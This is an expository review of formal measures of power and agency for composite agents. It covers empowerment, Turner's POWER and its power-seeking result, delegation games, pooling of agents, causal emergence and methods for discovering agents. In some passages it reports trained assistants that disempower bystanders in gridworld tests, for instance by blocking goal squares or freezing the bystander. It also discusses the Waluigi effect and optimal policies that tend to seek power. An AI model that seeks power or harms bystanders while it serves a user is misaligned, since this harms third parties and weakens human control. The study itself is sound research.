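P has a more serious limitation for composite agents, since it counts only what individuals can attain. Suppose the two managers at the bank, which carries out an order only if both enter it, must each enter one of 15 orders, and the possible goals are the 15 orders and "nothing happens". If the second manager is equally likely to enter any order, the first has only a 1 in 15 chance of getting a particular order carried out. If we ignore discounting and goals already attained, each manager's power is −0.09 bits (with ζ = 2). Together they can bring about any of the 16 outcomes with certainty, which would be 4 bits of power.

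In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest including such cases by defining the *collective power* of every subgroup by how well its members could together attain goals they share, and then basing P on all these figures. The bank would need three figures, one for each manager and one for the pair. A group of ten people has 1,023 subgroups, counting single members and the whole group.

They do not develop the idea, and the formula would give it an odd effect. With ξ = 2, including the pair's 4 bits barely changes P, from −1.185 for the two managers alone to −1.188. But if something prevented the managers from coordinating and the pair's power fell to 0 bits, P would drop to −1.71. This asymmetry may suit an AI system that is meant to avoid breaking up groups. Someone would still have to specify which goals each subgroup might share and how its members would behave if they pursued them.

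### POWER for a single agent

Another approach measures an agent's success by rewards of any size instead of by whether it attains a goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a quantity they call POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. It uses reward functions, each of which assigns every state a number for how good that state is. The *optimal value* V*(s) is the most reward, discounted by a factor γ per step, that the agent could expect to collect from state s onwards. POWER is based on its average over possible reward functions R:

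POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor in front turns the total into a reward per step, which stays finite when γ is close to 1.

Suppose each room in a building has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its room has a POWER of ½, the average reward of one room. If it can either stay or move permanently to a second room, its POWER is ⅔, the average of the higher of the two rewards. If the second room always sends it back after one step, the agent can collect that room's reward only every other step, and its POWER is 0.59 with γ = 0.9. If it can reach any of k rooms in one step and stay there, its POWER is k/(k + 1). Going from ten rooms to a hundred raises POWER only from 0.91 to 0.99, while empowerment doubles from 3.32 to 6.64 bits.

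The choice of reward functions matters here as much as the list of goals does for individual power. If the only reward function considered rewards being switched off, an agent that is off has the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open.

### POWER in games with several players

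*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), a forum post by Jacob Stavrianos and Alexander Turner, extends the measure to several agents. Each player has a range of possible goals, and all players act at the same time. A player's POWER is the expected reward from their best action, given how the others play, averaged over the player's possible goals.

Their main result concerns *constant-sum* games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. In such a game, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only their own play. This follows because each player's best action earns at least as much as their actual one, and the players' actual actions earn c in total.

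For example, Anna and Ben each show one side of a coin. Anna wins if the sides match, and Ben wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so c = 1.

| How they play | Anna's POWER | Ben's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both toss their coins | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Anna shows heads 60% of the time, Ben tosses | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Both always show heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If Anna tosses her coin instead of favouring heads, her own POWER stays at 0.5 and Ben's falls from 0.6 to 0.5. POWER measures the opportunities that the other players leave open, whether or not the player uses them. When everyone plays an equilibrium, there are few such opportunities. If the rules then change but c does not, and everyone settles into a new equilibrium, any player's gain in POWER equals the combined loss of the others.

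Readers disagreed about how much this shows. One found it fairly obvious that better play leaves opponents with less POWER. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that total POWER is higher the worse everybody plays, and suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner answered that using shares would force the total to be constant when it isn't, and that our naive intuitions about power may be wrong here.

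Anna and Ben have one point each, but their total of 2 has no clear meaning for the pair. When both always show heads, Anna wins, and Ben could win by switching to tails. The total counts both opportunities to win, even though only one of them can win at a time.

Stavrianos and Turner conjectured that in other games too, one player's gain in POWER tends to reduce the others', depending on how far the players' goals conflict. For games at the opposite extreme, where all players receive the same reward, they suspected that total POWER equals the sum of what each player would have if everyone else helped as much as possible. That cannot be true for every way of playing. If Anna and Ben both get 1 for choosing the same door out of two, and both choose by tossing a coin, each has a POWER of 0.5 instead of 1. This is an equilibrium, since neither can improve the result alone. A follow-up post,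 *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, describes the earlier finding for shared rewards as only partial.

When Turner republished Stavrianos's post, he added a warning that treating reward functions as an AI system's goals is a misconception, because rewards shape a system during training rather than specifying what it wants. This matters for predicting how trained systems behave, but it matters less for POWER as a measure, which uses reward functions only as a list of aims an agent might have.

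### Helping one person at another's expense

Such trade-offs can arise unintentionally when an assistant tries to empower a person. In *AvE* (2020), Yuqing Du and colleagues trained assistants to increase a person's control over their surroundings without guessing the person's goal. The assistant clears a path instead of carrying the person to a destination. Du and colleagues believed they were the first to use empowerment successfully to assist real people, though their method could not outperform an assistant that knew the goal.

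*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), by Vivek Myers and colleagues, continued this work but assumed only one human. They note that this amounts to treating everyone other than the assistant as a single agent to empower. An assistant could therefore increase what the group can do while reducing what one member can do. Myers and colleagues also warn that empowerment may conflict with what a person wants if pursuing one goal means giving up the ability to pursue others.

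*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* examines how assisting a user affects a bystander. The user, the bystander and an assistant share a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each head for a goal square, and when they reach it, a new one appears elsewhere. The assistant learns by trial and error to maximize the user's effective empowerment, a version of empowerment that omits the maximum over action distributions. Its training does not take the bystander's empowerment into account.

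To estimate a person's empowerment, the researchers have that person take each possible first action equally often. Everyone then moves at random, and the estimate is how much information the first action gives about the person's position after three steps. An assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total discounted empowerment over a run is lower than with an assistant that acts at random.

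The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. For comparison, they also trained assistants that infer the user's goal and help with that. The table shows how often each type disempowered the bystander:

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
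| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The figures of 27 to 56% for empowerment are weaker evidence than they seem. Any drop in the bystander's empowerment counts under the paper's definition, so an assistant whose side effects helped as often as they harmed would score about 50%. The layouts are also unusual, because the generator surrounds the user with boxes and keeps the other boxes away from the bystander's shortest path. The percentages show that bystanders can be harmed in many layouts, but they don't show how common this harm would be elsewhere.

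The individual cases are more convincing. In one layout, an assistant limited to pushing boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal square for the rest of the run. In another, the assistant sometimes arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it. Assistants that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander when the user was nearby. The researchers suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as a disturbance. The empowerment calculation already includes random movement by the bystander, which may be why the assistants that used it had less reason to intervene.

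Whether an assistant counts as disempowering a bystander can depend on the baseline. In another case, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box in place because the user had no use for that corner. This counts as disempowerment compared with a randomly acting assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident, but the bystander lost nothing compared with having no assistant.

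The paper also tests a remedy, in which the assistant maximizes the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The researchers used 110 layouts in which a person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less. With more bystanders, the assistant would need to know what actions each of them can take, which the researchers say may be unrealistic.

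An equal-weight sum also allows large losses for a bystander. If the user rises from 1 bit to 3 and the bystander falls from 1 bit to 0, the sum increases from 2 to 3 bits. With the same figures, P in Heitzig and Potham's formula with ξ = 2 falls from 1 to −0.02, so an assistant that maximized P would reject the change. The paper did not test such an objective, which would probably protect bystanders better but might leave the user even worse off.

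## Composite agents with aims of their own

Three partners run a firm and vote separately on whether to open shops in Leeds, York and Hull. Each wants a different two of the three shops and thinks that opening all three would ruin the firm. Every shop gets two votes, so the firm opens all three, which no partner wants. The measures described so far don't capture this problem, even when added together. The partners score high on them because their votes can produce any of eight combinations of shops, a joint capacity of 3 bits, and each partner decides whether a shop opens whenever the other two disagree about it.

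*Notes on Compositional Agency* conjectures that large groups tend to acquire survival as an aim of their own. On this account, more than about a thousand people can't communicate well enough to agree on complex values, so they settle on the simplest aim they can all expect one another to share. The examples include communist states that turned to nationalism. These cases are weak evidence, because groups that did not put survival first are less likely to have lasted long enough to serve as examples.

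### Acting through agents

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study what happens when people act through agents with aims of their own. In a *delegation game*, each of several *principals* leaves all decisions to one agent, and the agents then deal with one another. In their main example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. The cars' scores depend on speed and comfort, and a car loses points if the other takes the same road. The passengers have different tastes:

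| First car, second car | Cars' scores | Passengers' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway, beach | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beach, motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beach, beach | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car scores higher on the motorway whatever the other does, so if each pursues its own score, both take the motorway. The passengers then average 2.5, although they could have averaged 5.

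Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each of which runs from 0 to 1:

- *Individual alignment* compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. In the example, one converts both sets of scores to a scale from −1 to 1 and finds the largest difference, d, on any outcome. Alignment is 1 − d/2. The first car has an alignment of only 1/3, because it dislikes its passenger's favourite outcome. The second has 5/6.
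- *Individual capability* is how far an agent gets from the worst result available to it towards the best, given what the others do. A car that always takes the motorway has a capability of 1.
- *Collective alignment* is how closely the members' preferences match the group's average welfare, with more weight for members whose preferences are stronger. It is 1/3 for the cars. The same calculation gives 5/8 for the passengers.
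- *Collective capability* is how well the agents overcome their selfish incentives. If they make no individual mistakes, it is the share of the gap they close between the worst Nash equilibrium and the highest possible average score. Two cars on the motorway have a collective capability of 0, and two cars that always take different roads have 1.

Sourbut and colleagues decided against counting an agent's available strategies, which would have been closer to empowerment, because having fewer options can help. For instance, someone who commits to a course of action in advance can force an opponent to back down.

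Perfectly aligned and capable individuals can still do badly together. Suppose two people each get 0.99 if both cooperate and 0.01 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other person gets nothing. Defecting is always better for the individual, so the only equilibrium gives each person 0.01. This can happen even when their preferences are similar. In the traveller's dilemma, two travellers claim compensation for lost luggage, and the airline pays both the lower of the two claims, with a small bonus for whoever claimed less and a small penalty for the other. Both want the lower claim to be high, but each gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to make the lowest possible claim. As the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment approaches 1, but at equilibrium the travellers get almost none of what they could have had.

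### A bound on what the principals lose

The main theorem limits the principals' *loss*, the difference between the highest average welfare they could have had and what they get:

loss ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

The first term is the loss from individual misalignment. IAᵢ is the alignment of agent i, m̂ᵢ is the strength of its principal's preferences, n is the number of principals, and K depends on how one measures distance between preferences. The bracket contains the agents' own losses. Their highest possible average welfare is w*, their welfare in the worst equilibrium is w₀, and the lowest welfare they might reach given their individual mistakes is w_ε. CC is their collective capability, and r converts their welfare into the principals'. The remainder R appears when the agents weigh the principals' interests differently from how the average does.

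A second bound depends on the principals' collective alignment, CA. If every principal could have their favourite outcome at once, their average welfare would exceed the best achievable average by at most (K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − CA).

The proofs of both bounds are sound, but the bounds can be very loose. When both cars take the motorway, the three terms of the first bound are 2.33, 0.67 and 0.67 (with r = 2/3), so the passengers lose at most 3.67. They actually lose 2.5 and would lose only 3.5 in the worst outcome, so the bound rules out no possible outcome for these two cars.

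Solving all four problems is neither strictly necessary nor strictly sufficient for good outcomes, though Sourbut and colleagues describe it as both in general. Two cars that always take different roads might settle on the passengers' best outcome even though the first car is poorly aligned. Perfectly aligned and capable agents guarantee only that no principal could do better without another doing worse, as the paper proves. If one passenger is going to a wedding and the other to a supermarket, cars that give both trips equal weight may send the shopper by the faster road.

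The researchers tested the bounds on random games with about ten outcomes. They varied one measure at a time, held the others at 0.9, and drew 25 games at each step. The principals' average welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes and with the other measures fixed at values from 0 to 1, but the bounds became looser in larger games and at lower values. A further 100,000 simulated games showed that principals can lose out even when the agents are perfectly aligned and get the most they can for themselves, if the agents weigh their principals' interests unequally. The simulations confirm that the mathematics works as intended, but they aren't evidence about real agents.

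In another experiment, the researchers tried to estimate the four measures from samples of 100 random games, and found this far easier for alignment than for capability. They estimated collective capability by dividing the lowest average score that the agents achieve together by the highest. This gives only an upper limit, which can be misleading. For example, cars with no collective capability average between 3 and 4, so their estimate could be as high as 0.75.

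### Two ways to merge agents

Delegation games keep the agents separate. Lee and colleagues, whose agents are probability distributions over outcomes, merge them. They equate an outcome's value with the logarithm of its probability because language models learn by maximizing the log-probability of their training text. If Pᵢ(o) is the probability that member i gives to outcome o, and the weights βᵢ add up to 1, two standard ways of combining the members are

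Logarithmic pool: P(o) = (1/Z) Π Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ

Linear pool: P(o) = Σ βᵢPᵢ(o)

where Z rescales the products so that they sum to 1. The logarithmic pool adds up the members' weighted values and turns the result back into probabilities. It gives every member with a positive weight a veto, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. The linear pool, which lets a randomly chosen member decide, gives nobody a veto.

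As a formula, a member's *gain* from joining the composite is

Δᵢ = Σ P(o) log₂ Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log₂ Pᵢ(o)

Suppose two friends are choosing dinner and have equal weights:

| | Pizza | Curry | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|
| First friend | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Second friend | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| Logarithmic pool | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% |
| Linear pool | 90% | 5% | 5% |

The logarithmic pool takes the square root of the product of the two probabilities for each dish, which gives 0.9, 0.03 and 0.03. Dividing these by their sum, 0.96, gives the figures in the table. The first friend values the three dishes at −0.15, −3.47 and −6.64 bits. The average of these values is −0.516 bits under the friend's own distribution, −0.459 under the logarithmic pool and −0.643 under the linear pool. Each friend therefore gains 0.057 bits from the logarithmic pool and loses 0.127 from the linear pool.

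Both friends gain because the logarithmic pool moves probability from the dishes they disagree about to their shared favourite. It is harder for both to gain when they favour that dish less strongly. In the earlier dinner example, the friends gave pizza only 60%, and both gained because each gave the other's second choice just 0.01%. If each had given it more than roughly 0.048%, both would have lost.

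### When someone has to lose

With only two outcomes, a member that gives the first outcome probability xᵢ has a gain of

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) log₂ [xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)]

where x is the composite's probability for that outcome. In a logarithmic pool, x always lies between the members' own probabilities. If one friend gives pizza 60% and the other 90%, the pool gives it 79%. The first friend gains 0.11 bits because pizza has become more likely, and the second loses 0.36 bits because it has become less likely. If the friends prefer different dishes, both lose. Lee and colleagues prove this for two agents, but in larger groups too, the formula shows that the member with the highest or the lowest probability must lose, unless all members agree.

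The result depends on equating what an agent values with what it expects. The paper also constructs a case in which each of two agents is almost certain of one outcome but would prefer the other, and pooling benefits both.

For the linear pool, the proof takes the weighted average of all the members' gains:

Σ βᵢΔᵢ = [Σ βᵢH(Pᵢ) − H(P)] − Σ βᵢD(P‖Pᵢ)

H is entropy, and D measures how far the composite's distribution is from a member's. The average of different distributions always has more entropy than those distributions have on average, so the bracket is negative. D is never negative, so the expression is negative and at least one member loses. This holds for any number of outcomes.

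Lee and colleagues state that, with a logarithmic pool and at least three outcomes, a group of any size can have distributions that let every member gain, whatever the weights, as long as no member has all the weight. Their construction gives each of n members a private second choice and therefore needs n + 1 outcomes, but the theorem is still true with only three. One can divide the members into two camps, give everyone in a camp the same distribution, and apply the construction for two agents to the camps. The paper also proves that for some sets of agents, no choice of weights lets every member gain.

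### Parts of parts

The theory is also meant to apply to members that are themselves composites. Replacing a member with sub-agents whose logarithmic pool equals that member, and dividing its weight among them accordingly, leaves the overall composite unchanged. But a member can gain from a merger while one of its sub-agents loses. For example, suppose the first friend consists of two equally weighted sides, one that dislikes sushi and gives it a probability of 0.1%, and one that likes it more and gives it 9.2%. Their pool is the first friend's distribution from the table. When the first friend merges with the second, the first friend gains 0.057 bits, but the side that dislikes sushi loses 0.10 bits.

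Any agent with at least two possible outcomes can also be split into any number of distinct parts. The proof chooses all but one of the parts almost freely, then constructs the last so that the product of all the parts matches the original agent. Countless sets of parts fit equally well, so the mathematics can't determine which parts an agent really has. A related theorem keeps some parts fixed and states that all the parts will be distinct, which is impossible if two of the fixed parts are identical.

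Splitting an agent into slightly altered copies of itself can make every copy strictly better off, although Lee and colleagues claim that it never can. Suppose one friend gives pizza 90%, curry 6% and sushi 4%, and the other swaps the figures for curry and sushi. Both gain about 0.002 bits by merging, and the gain stays positive however close those two figures are, as long as they differ. The claim does hold for small changes that alter how strongly the copies favour the composite's likelier outcomes, because some copies then gain only if others lose. In the counterexample, however, the friends differ only over two dishes that the composite considers equally unlikely.

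The paper applies its framework to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful reportedly makes it easier to push into the opposite character. The effect is named after the villainous counterpart of Luigi, a video-game hero. Lee and colleagues prove that if training gives more weight to a benevolent sub-agent while the model's overall behaviour barely changes, either an opposing sub-agent must gain weight or other benevolent ones must lose it.

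The paper also describes a special case in which the opposing sub-agent has to gain weight. It assumes that there is only one such sub-agent and that none of the others loses weight. This case can never occur, because the weights must add up to 1. If the benevolent sub-agent gains weight and no other loses any, the opposing one must lose weight. The general theorem still holds, but it does not show that making a model kinder must strengthen its opposite. The paper does not test the effect on an actual model.

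### What counts as a gain

Neither theory measures what an agent could do. Sourbut and colleagues compare what principals get with the best outcome available, so removing good options can make a situation look better. If the beach road closes, both cars have to take the motorway. The passengers still average 2.5, but their loss falls from 2.5 to zero because nothing better is possible. Each car also has an individual capability of 1, the maximum, because its only option is also its best, and a prisoner who can't do anything would get the same score.

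Gains from pooling are even less related to influence. For example, a third friend might have no say in the decision and give pizza 90% and the other two dishes 5% each. Under the logarithmic pool of the first two friends, the third gains 0.156 bits, more than either of them, despite having zero empowerment over dinner.

The gain may not require a partner. Each of the first two friends, eating alone, could order pizza every time and get an average value of −0.15 bits, which is better than the −0.459 bits they get by merging. The measure makes merging look more useful than it is because it compares the composite with a friend who picks dishes at random, in proportion to how much they like them.

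Both theories still measure something that capacity leaves out. Joint capacity would not change if the three partners voted for shops they all wanted, but a delegation game with the partners as principals and the firm's decisions as outcomes would measure the difference. A full assessment of a composite agent must therefore separately consider what the members can do, what the whole can do, and whether the members want the result.

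### Coalitions and hierarchies

Richard Ngo's *Coalitional agency* (2024) argues that intelligent agents may remain coalitions of goals instead of becoming strict hierarchies in which everything else serves one goal. It treats goals as sub-agents that look after their own interests. As an agent learns more, it has reason to simplify its goals, but the concepts behind those goals also change. In Ngo's example, a medieval believer whose highest goal is to reach heaven stops believing in heaven, and could then drop the goal or adapt it, for instance to avoiding torture in this life. Ngo expects an agent's goals to bargain over such revisions, so a goal that gained influence early might keep it even after other parts of the agent have become much more intelligent.

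Ngo compares this to how adults respect the wishes of their younger selves, and to how the American states kept rights of their own when they formed a union. Keeping old promises also becomes easier as an agent gains resources.

Suppose Anna and Ben are dividing a cake, and each values cake in proportion to how much they get. A composite agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their values gives the whole cake to whoever has more weight, or is indifferent between all divisions if the weights are equal. A coalition could instead agree that Anna cuts and Ben chooses, which protects them both. Logarithmic pooling can't express this agreement, because it also adds up weighted values, and with equal weights it makes every division equally likely. The theory that Ngo later developed with Lee and Kondor therefore does not yet describe the coalitions Ngo has in mind.

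Ngo calls the idea speculative and concedes several difficulties. Sub-agents with simple goals probably do not understand their situation well enough to bargain. Nothing outside the agent enforces the bargains, so a later version may break a disadvantageous promise made by an earlier, less intelligent version. Ngo suggests that an agent might keep such promises because breaking them would give its future self a reason to do the same. Letting many sub-agents influence every decision could also lead to what the economist Robin Hanson calls organizational rot, in which the parts of an organization become so entangled that it stops working well.

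The best reply to Ngo is that a coalition that works well tends to stop being a coalition, because its parts specialize, lose the ability to act alone and become components of something with a single purpose. A Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small animals that can't survive separately, and an observer can predict its behavior well by treating it as one animal. The American example partly supports this reply, since the union used force to keep the eleven states that tried to leave in 1860 and 1861.

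Lee and colleagues' result about linear pools implies that letting a randomly chosen member rule never benefits everyone. Because their measure penalizes any added randomness, the result is little evidence about whether real coalitions last. Whether a coalition lasts probably depends more on whether its members could still leave or obstruct it if it broke its promises to them.

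## At what scale an agent exists and acts

Before measuring what a composite agent can do, we have to decide who belongs to it and how finely to describe its actions and their results. Both choices affect the measurement in the example of Anna and Ben's heaters, where a meter counts how many are running. We can treat the pair as the agent, or treat Anna alone as the agent and Ben as part of her surroundings. We can record the exact meter reading, or only whether the room is cold (no heater on) or warm (one or two on).

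| What counts as the agent | Exact reading (bits) | Cold or warm (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben, who may coordinate | 1.585 | 1 |
| Anna alone, while Ben tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.32 |

Measures based on goals depend on the same choices. Someone who records only "cold" or "warm" can't list "exactly one heater on" as a possible goal.

In both rows, the coarser description gives the lower figure. According to the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's theory of *causal emergence*, a coarse description can also score higher than the detailed one.

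### A coarse description that scores higher

Hoel's theory uses *effective information*, the mutual information between a system's present state and its next state when someone sets the present state by intervention and chooses every state equally often. With n possible states,

EI = (1/n) Σ p(y|do(x)) log₂ [p(y|do(x)) / q(y)]

The sum runs over all present states x and next states y, and q(y) is the average probability of y under these interventions.

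*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) gives an example with four states, which we can picture as a cat being in one of three rooms of a house or in a locked shed. A cat that starts in any of the three rooms is equally likely to be in each of them an hour later. A cat in the shed stays there.

If we put the cat in each of the four places equally often, it is equally likely to be in each of them an hour later, so the uncertainty about its later position is 2 bits. If we know where we put it, the remaining uncertainty is 1.585 bits when we put it in the house and 0 bits when we put it in the shed, or 1.19 bits on average. The effective information is the difference, 0.81 bits.

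Now we describe the cat only as "in the house" or "in the shed" and choose each with probability 1/2. The cat is always where we put it, so the effective information is 1 bit. This is 0.19 bits higher than for the fine description, although we computed the coarse description entirely from the fine one.

Hoel explains the gain by splitting effective information into two factors. *Size* is the logarithm of the number of states, and *effectiveness*, which runs from 0 to 1, is how reliably each state leads to an outcome of its own. The fine description has a size of 2 bits and an effectiveness of 0.41. Merging the rooms halves the size but raises the effectiveness to 1. Hoel compares this to an error-correcting code, which sends fewer distinct signals so that each arrives reliably.

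The effect can also occur in a deterministic system. One of Hoel's networks consists of six deterministic logic gates, and many of the network's states lead to the same next state. The network scores 2.43 bits when described in full detail and 3 bits in its best coarse description.

### Where the gain comes from

A coarse description can't have more channel capacity than the fine description from which it is computed. The argument has four steps:

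1. Choosing a coarse state means choosing some fine state that belongs to it. The coarse choice U therefore affects the outcome only through the fine state X.
2. The coarse outcome V depends only on the fine outcome Y.
3. Information can't increase as it passes along such a chain, so I(U;V) is at most I(X;Y), where X has the probabilities that the coarse choice gives it.
4. By definition, I(X;Y) is at most the capacity of the fine description.

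In the cat example, the capacity is 1 bit at both levels. A uniform choice gives 0.81 bits under the fine description because it puts the cat in the house three-quarters of the time. If we put the cat in the shed half the time and in each room a sixth of the time, the fine description also gives 1 bit. A uniform choice understated the control of the agent with 100 actions for the same reason.

A coarse description can even gain effective information while losing capacity. In another of Hoel's examples, six of eight states lead to a completely random next state, and the other two always stay as they are. Hoel's coarse description keeps only the two reliable states. This raises the effective information from 0.63 bits to 1 bit but lowers the capacity from 1.25 bits to 1 bit. The full system has more capacity because a random state usually leads to an outcome that neither reliable state can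 produce, so it can serve as a third signal.

Hoel acknowledges that channel capacity is an upper limit on the effective information of any description and argues that the best descriptions come close to it. That is a reason to use a good coarse description when planning experiments, but not to think that a firm can do more when we describe it by its decisions instead of its employees' actions. If a composite agent has more capacity than its members, the extra must come from where we draw the boundary or from how the members coordinate.

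### Criticisms and replies

Computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the two levels receive different interventions, and that the difference between the levels would disappear if the interventions were the same. In *a primer on causal emergence*, Hoel replied that coarse causal relationships would then depend on irrelevant details. For example, measuring how strongly a light switch controls a bulb would require weighting "up" and "down" by the number of microscopic states in each.

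This is a fair objection to carrying a uniform distribution over from the fine level to the coarse one. But we can avoid the problem by taking the maximum at each level, which doesn't require counting atoms or treating all states equally. The coarse description then loses its advantage, as Aaronson expected.

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, criticize how Hoel's method averages within coarse states. Their example is total cholesterol, which combines two kinds that might have opposite effects on heart disease. The effect of raising the total then depends on which kind increases, but Hoel's method always uses an equal mixture. They also show that merging states and leaving out variables can give different results depending on the order.

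They apply the first criticism to a system of eight states in which Hoel merges seven that have different effects. The first state never leads to the sixth or seventh, while the fourth leads to one of them three times in seven. The ambiguity is harmless at the coarse level here, because all seven states always lead back to the merged group. It would matter if they led out of the group at different rates, as with cholesterol.

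*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes a related defect in the search for the highest effective information. The search doesn't check whether the coarse states obey laws of their own, so it may choose a description that predicts badly. Later versions by other researchers require coarse states to predict fine ones to a set accuracy.

Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, examined over a dozen measures from philosophy, statistics, psychology and genetics, and found cases of causal emergence with all of them. The effect is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to effective information, but this finding doesn't affect the limit on capacity.

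### The revised theory

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) drops the size factor and compares descriptions by effectiveness alone. It follows a path from the finest description to a coarser one and credits each level with the effectiveness it adds, rather than picking a single best level. For the cat, effectiveness is 0.41 with four places. It rises by 0.17 to 0.58 when we merge two rooms, and by another 0.42 to 1 when we merge all three. Hoel also measures how evenly such gains are spread over the levels, and calls the result *emergent complexity*.

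Hoel's revision addresses some of the criticisms. It discards any coarse description that fails to match the fine one's behaviour over the next five steps, which would rule out cases like cholesterol. Hoel still recommends uniform interventions but reports that gains can appear even when states are weighted by how often they actually occur. Hoel concedes that the results depend on the chosen path, and that the number of possible descriptions grows too fast to search them all in larger systems.

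The revised theory is less suitable than the original, however, for measuring what an agent can do. Suppose there are two houses with four rooms each, and the cat never changes house. Each hour it stays in its room with probability 0.7 and otherwise moves to one of the other three at random. The fine description has a capacity of 1.64 bits and an effectiveness of 0.55. If we record only the house, the effectiveness rises to 1, but the capacity falls to 1 bit. Under the revised theory this is a gain of 0.45, although someone limited to the coarse description has lost more than a third of their control over where the cat will be. Effectiveness measures capacity relative to the maximum possible for a given number of states, and high effectiveness is easier to reach with fewer states.

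### Finding agents by experiment

So far the boundary of the agent has been a choice. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to find agents instead of assuming them. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm is an agent under this definition because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, since it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

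Their main example is a mouse between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so a mouse that goes right finds it 70% of the time. The method separates what happens on a single run from the rules behind it, such as how slippery the ice is, where the cheese tends to be, and how the mouse decides. It then proceeds roughly as follows:

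1. Change one rule while holding the others fixed, give the mouse time to learn, and see whether its way of deciding changes.
2. Repeat the test after cutting off everything that the changed variable affects. A mouse that still responds to the location of the cheese cares about cheese for its own sake. It would stop responding to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got cheese, so it cares about its position only as a means.
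3. Cut off all the effects of the mouse's choice. If it stops responding, it had been choosing for the sake of the consequences.
4. Link each decision to the aims that pass these tests, and assign linked decisions and aims to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this method identifies the correct agents if, among other things, all agents choose optimally and the experimenter can set every rule at will. It therefore needs a lot of experimental data, which can be collected in a software simulation but rarely in a firm.

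The test measures something different from empowerment. A clockwork mouse that could roll either way on the same ice would have the same empowerment over its position as the real mouse, 0.19 bits, but it would fail the test because it would still roll to the right after the cheese moved. A thermostat also fails. It has plasticity because it responds to temperature, but if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because they would have built it differently for a cooler. A program trained by trial and error generally fails once its policy is frozen, but the training process that produced it passes.

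The number of agents the method finds in a composite agent depends on which variables the modeller includes. Many learning programs have an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The method finds two agents here, because the actor aims to choose the actions the critic rates highest and the critic aims to predict accurately. If the modeller leaves out the critic's variables, the method finds one agent that seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate. But a modeller who overlooks that the actor is an agent might conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the world, because the critic can predict accurately without doing so.

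The method also merges agents that share an aim. When a person and a robot both work towards the person's satisfaction, it treats them as one agent, which Kenton and colleagues consider an error to fix. The merger may be informative for someone studying a composite agent, but it hides the members, whose separate capacities still need measuring. The method also makes the opposite error, missing an agent whose choices benefit it only by changing how someone else decides.

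### Individuals as processes that predict themselves

A second approach needs only observations. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, start from the idea that an individual carries information from its own past into its future. If S is the present state of a candidate individual, S′ its next state, and E the present state of its surroundings, two of their measures are

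Autonomy = I(S;S′)

Non-closure = I(E;S′|S)

Autonomy is how well a candidate agent's state predicts its own next state. Non-closure is how much knowing the surroundings improves that prediction. One enlarges the candidate step by step, keeping a new part if it raises autonomy and lowers non-closure.

Suppose the two colleagues who copy each other's shirts each chose their first shirt by tossing a coin. Over many such pairs, one colleague's shirt does not help predict what that person will wear the next day, so a single colleague has an autonomy of zero and a non-closure of 1 bit. The pair has an autonomy of 2 bits and a non-closure of zero, so the method correctly draws the boundary around both.

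The method fails if the colleagues always start in different colours. Each then alternates between red and blue, so each has an autonomy of 1 bit and a non-closure of zero. Including the other person improves neither figure, so the method draws the boundary around one person, even though each still copies the other. Krakauer et al. note that closure in their sense doesn't imply causal independence.

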